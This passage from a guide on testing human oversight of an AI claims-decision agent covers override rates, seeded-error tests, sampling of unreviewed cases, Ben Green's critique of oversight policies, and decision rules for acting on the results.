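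If an outlier turns out to be a poor reviewer, the agency has to find and reopen her decisions. The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data regulator, recommends logging reviewers' decisions and reasons, and having a process to re-review or overturn a "rogue" reviewer's decisions.

### What a falling override rate means

The override rate depends on three quantities: the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong (e), the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch (d), and the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change (f). The formula is

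override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Suppose that 10 per cent of the decisions under review in the invented agency are wrong, and that officers catch 60 per cent of these and wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct ones. The override rate is then 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 6.9 per cent.

A few months later the rate has fallen to about 3 per cent. The officers may have become careless, or the agent may have improved:

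| For every 240 reviews | At first | Officers catch less | Agent improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions under review | 24 (10%) | 24 (10%) | 8 (3.3%) |
| Share that officers catch | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Override rate | 6.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Wrong decisions that officers miss | 10 | 19 | 3 |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but the careless officers miss six times as many wrong decisions. A manager who assumed a low rate meant rubber-stamping could retrain officers who were doing well. If she assumed it meant a better agent, about 19 wrong decisions a day could go unnoticed.

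### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to measure whether people catch it. If the invented agency added 3 a day to its review queue, it would have 60 results after 20 working days. If officers caught 36, their catch rate would still be 60 per cent, which would probably mean the agent had improved. If they caught only 12, their rate would have fallen to 20 per cent, which would mean the officers had become worse at reviewing.

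A catch rate of 60 per cent measured on 60 cases has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60)), so the true rate is probably between 48 and 72 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish 60 per cent from 20 per cent, but not from 55. Seeding four times as many errors would halve the margin, but it would also make errors more common than in ordinary work. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the test could overstate the catch rate.

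Each officer would see only about 15 seeded errors a month, so the margin of error for one officer would be about 25 percentage points. That is far too wide to rank her against her colleagues.

The agency should also count different kinds of error separately. Officers might catch 26 of 30 misread fares but only 10 of 30 forged receipts. The total would still be 36 of 60, which doesn't show that two in three forgeries get through.

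A second officer can recheck a sample of the overrides to find out how often officers change correct decisions, which seeded errors don't measure. At the original rate, officers would change about 17 decisions a day, and about 2 of those changes would be mistakes.

Some official guidance supports the method. One option the ICO lists is "mystery shopping exercises", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Spain's AESIA recommends a similar test mode. Neither specifies how many test cases to use.

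A seeded error must never reach a claimant, so the invented agency needs several safeguards:

- *Invented claimants.* Staff should copy the mistake from a real past case but not the person. If they altered a live claim, a real traveller would wait for her money while officers took the test.
- *A block outside the reviewer's control.* Each test claim carries a mark that she cannot see. The payment and letter systems reject anything with that mark, even if she approves it.
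- *Contact details that lead to the testers.* A careful officer may phone the claimant or the bus company.
- *A daily count.* Staff check that they have removed every test claim from the queue, and from the agency's statistics.

The agency should tell officers that it uses seeded errors, roughly how many, and what it does with the results. If officers discovered a secret test, they might treat every odd claim as a trick and stop trusting their managers. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue. The agency should report results weekly, because an officer who heard at 10 a.m. that she had found the day's test claim might relax for the rest of the day.

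### Checking the cases no reviewer saw

Seeded errors measure only what happens to claims that reach a reviewer. In the invented agency, 1,760 of the 2,000 daily claims never reach one. The blind re-review that checks the agent's confidence scores can cover these claims too. Re-reviewing 10 of them a day, at 12 minutes each, would take two hours a day and produce 200 results a month.

Even if officers found no errors in 200 claims, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or about 26 claims a day. The agency could make better use of officers' time by sampling refusals more heavily than approvals, since a wrongful refusal usually does more harm.

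The ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, which covers automated recruitment, describes how checks can miss the people at greatest risk. A hiring manager may consider a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, then reject a low-scoring candidate with one click. An auditor who tested only the careful reviews would conclude that the manager was doing her job. An audit should therefore sample every route to a refusal, including those where a person supposedly made the decision.

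### Ben Green's objection

Some critics doubt that human oversight can pass tests like these. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial systems, because they give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm.

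Green argues that letting people override a bad algorithm does not fix it, and that an agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Suppose the invented agency's AI agent wrongly refuses claims because it misreads handwritten receipts. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of these refusals, the other 40 per cent still leave travellers without their money. The agency may also feel less pressure to fix the agent, because it can tell Parliament that an officer checks every refusal.

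Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. The public should be able to review this justification, and monitoring should continue after adoption. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because many policies only require an agency to name an overseer and leave it to others to discover if the overseer can't do the job.

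One reply is that oversight fails only under bad conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, and self-control. Many officials lack at least one of these, but an agency can often supply it. Green acknowledges counterevidence from Allegheny County, where child-welfare workers resisted many wrong scores. He also leaves open how good oversight could become.

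Another reply is that "oversight" covers tasks that differ widely in difficulty. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone. They consider synergy the most demanding. An officer who can't improve on the agent's ordinary decisions may still be able to run the queue when the agent breaks down.

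These replies narrow Green's first claim but strengthen his demand for evidence, because an agency can't know whether its own conditions are good enough without testing them. Gaube and colleagues share his concern that simply having an overseer can create an illusion of control.

Published research can't replace local tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* finds that most empirical work consists of controlled studies that use artificial verification tasks and proxy measures. Laboratory results, whether pessimistic or optimistic, may therefore not apply to experienced claims officers.

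Methods for testing oversight are still developing. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Establishing that officers press a stop button in time takes an experiment, since a checklist can only establish that the button exists. Gaube and colleagues still list evaluation among the open challenges, partly because legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into measurable criteria.

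Other researchers measure how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. An agency that compared suppliers on accuracy alone would miss this difference, which at 2,000 claims a day would mean 784 reviews instead of 592, or more than three extra officers.

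The invented agency could produce much of Green's evidence with a modest trial. Before launch, its officers would review 600 past claims with known answers, 60 of which the agent had decided wrongly. At 8 minutes a claim, this would take the four officers two and a half days:

| | Agent alone | Good review | Poor review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught | 0 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
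| Correct decisions wrongly changed | 0 of 540 | 5 of 540 | 54 of 540 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 60 | 29 | 102 |

Good review would roughly halve the number of errors, while poor review would leave more errors than the agent made alone. If the officers did poorly, the agency could repeat the trial with new claims, giving them more time and easier access to receipts. If they then did well, the design was probably at fault. If they still caught only a fifth of the errors, Green would be right about this task, and the agency should not rely on reviewers to make the agent safe.

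Officers will probably perform better in a trial than they do a year later, when the work is routine. The trial should therefore set a baseline for the seeded errors, not replace them.

### What the results should change

The agency should decide before the tests which results would lead to which action, because managers can explain away almost any number once they have seen it. Criterion 127 recommends a decision matrix for choosing which parts of an AI system need an update. The same matrix could include the people and the oversight conditions, with limits like these invented ones:

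| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A fault triggers no alert, or the alert goes to the wrong person | Rewrite the condition and repeat the test before launch |
| Alerts arrive on time, but takeovers at lunch exceed 10 minutes | Add an officer at lunch, and lengthen the payment hold until she starts |
| Officers catch fewer than 30 of 60 seeded errors | Use another 60 the next month and look for causes |
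| Officers catch fewer than 24 of 60 | Cut each officer's daily claims, and add staff to cover the rest |
| Officers miss most forged receipts even when they have enough time | Give them better evidence, or stop the agent from deciding claims that depend on it |
| Blind re-review finds more than 1 error in 100 unreviewed claims | Correct the agent's confidence scores or lower the escalation threshold, and add the staff this requires |
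| Reviewed decisions are worse than the agent's own | Redesign the review, and do not count it as a safeguard meanwhile |
| A stop switch fails on the live service | Withdraw the agent until the switch passes a new test |

The limit of 30 allows for chance. If the true catch rate were still 60 per cent, officers would catch fewer than 30 of 60 in about one month in 20. A single result just below the limit is therefore a reason to look again. A result below 24 would almost never happen by chance.

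Adding staff helps only if officers lack time. If officers catch 20 per cent of errors when they spend 8 minutes on each claim and the same share when they spend 16, hiring more of them would raise costs without catching more errors.

If the harm that remains after review exceeds the agency's limit, the agency should withdraw the agent, at least from the decisions concerned, such as medical refusals. An official whose budget does not depend on the agent's savings should sign the withdrawal decision.

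An agency that can't run its service without the agent will be reluctant to withdraw it, whatever the test results. The last test before launch should therefore be a full day without the agent, in which the four officers work from the continuity plan. At 160 claims a day they can't clear the queue, but the agency will learn whether they can find and pay the travellers who need money by the next morning.
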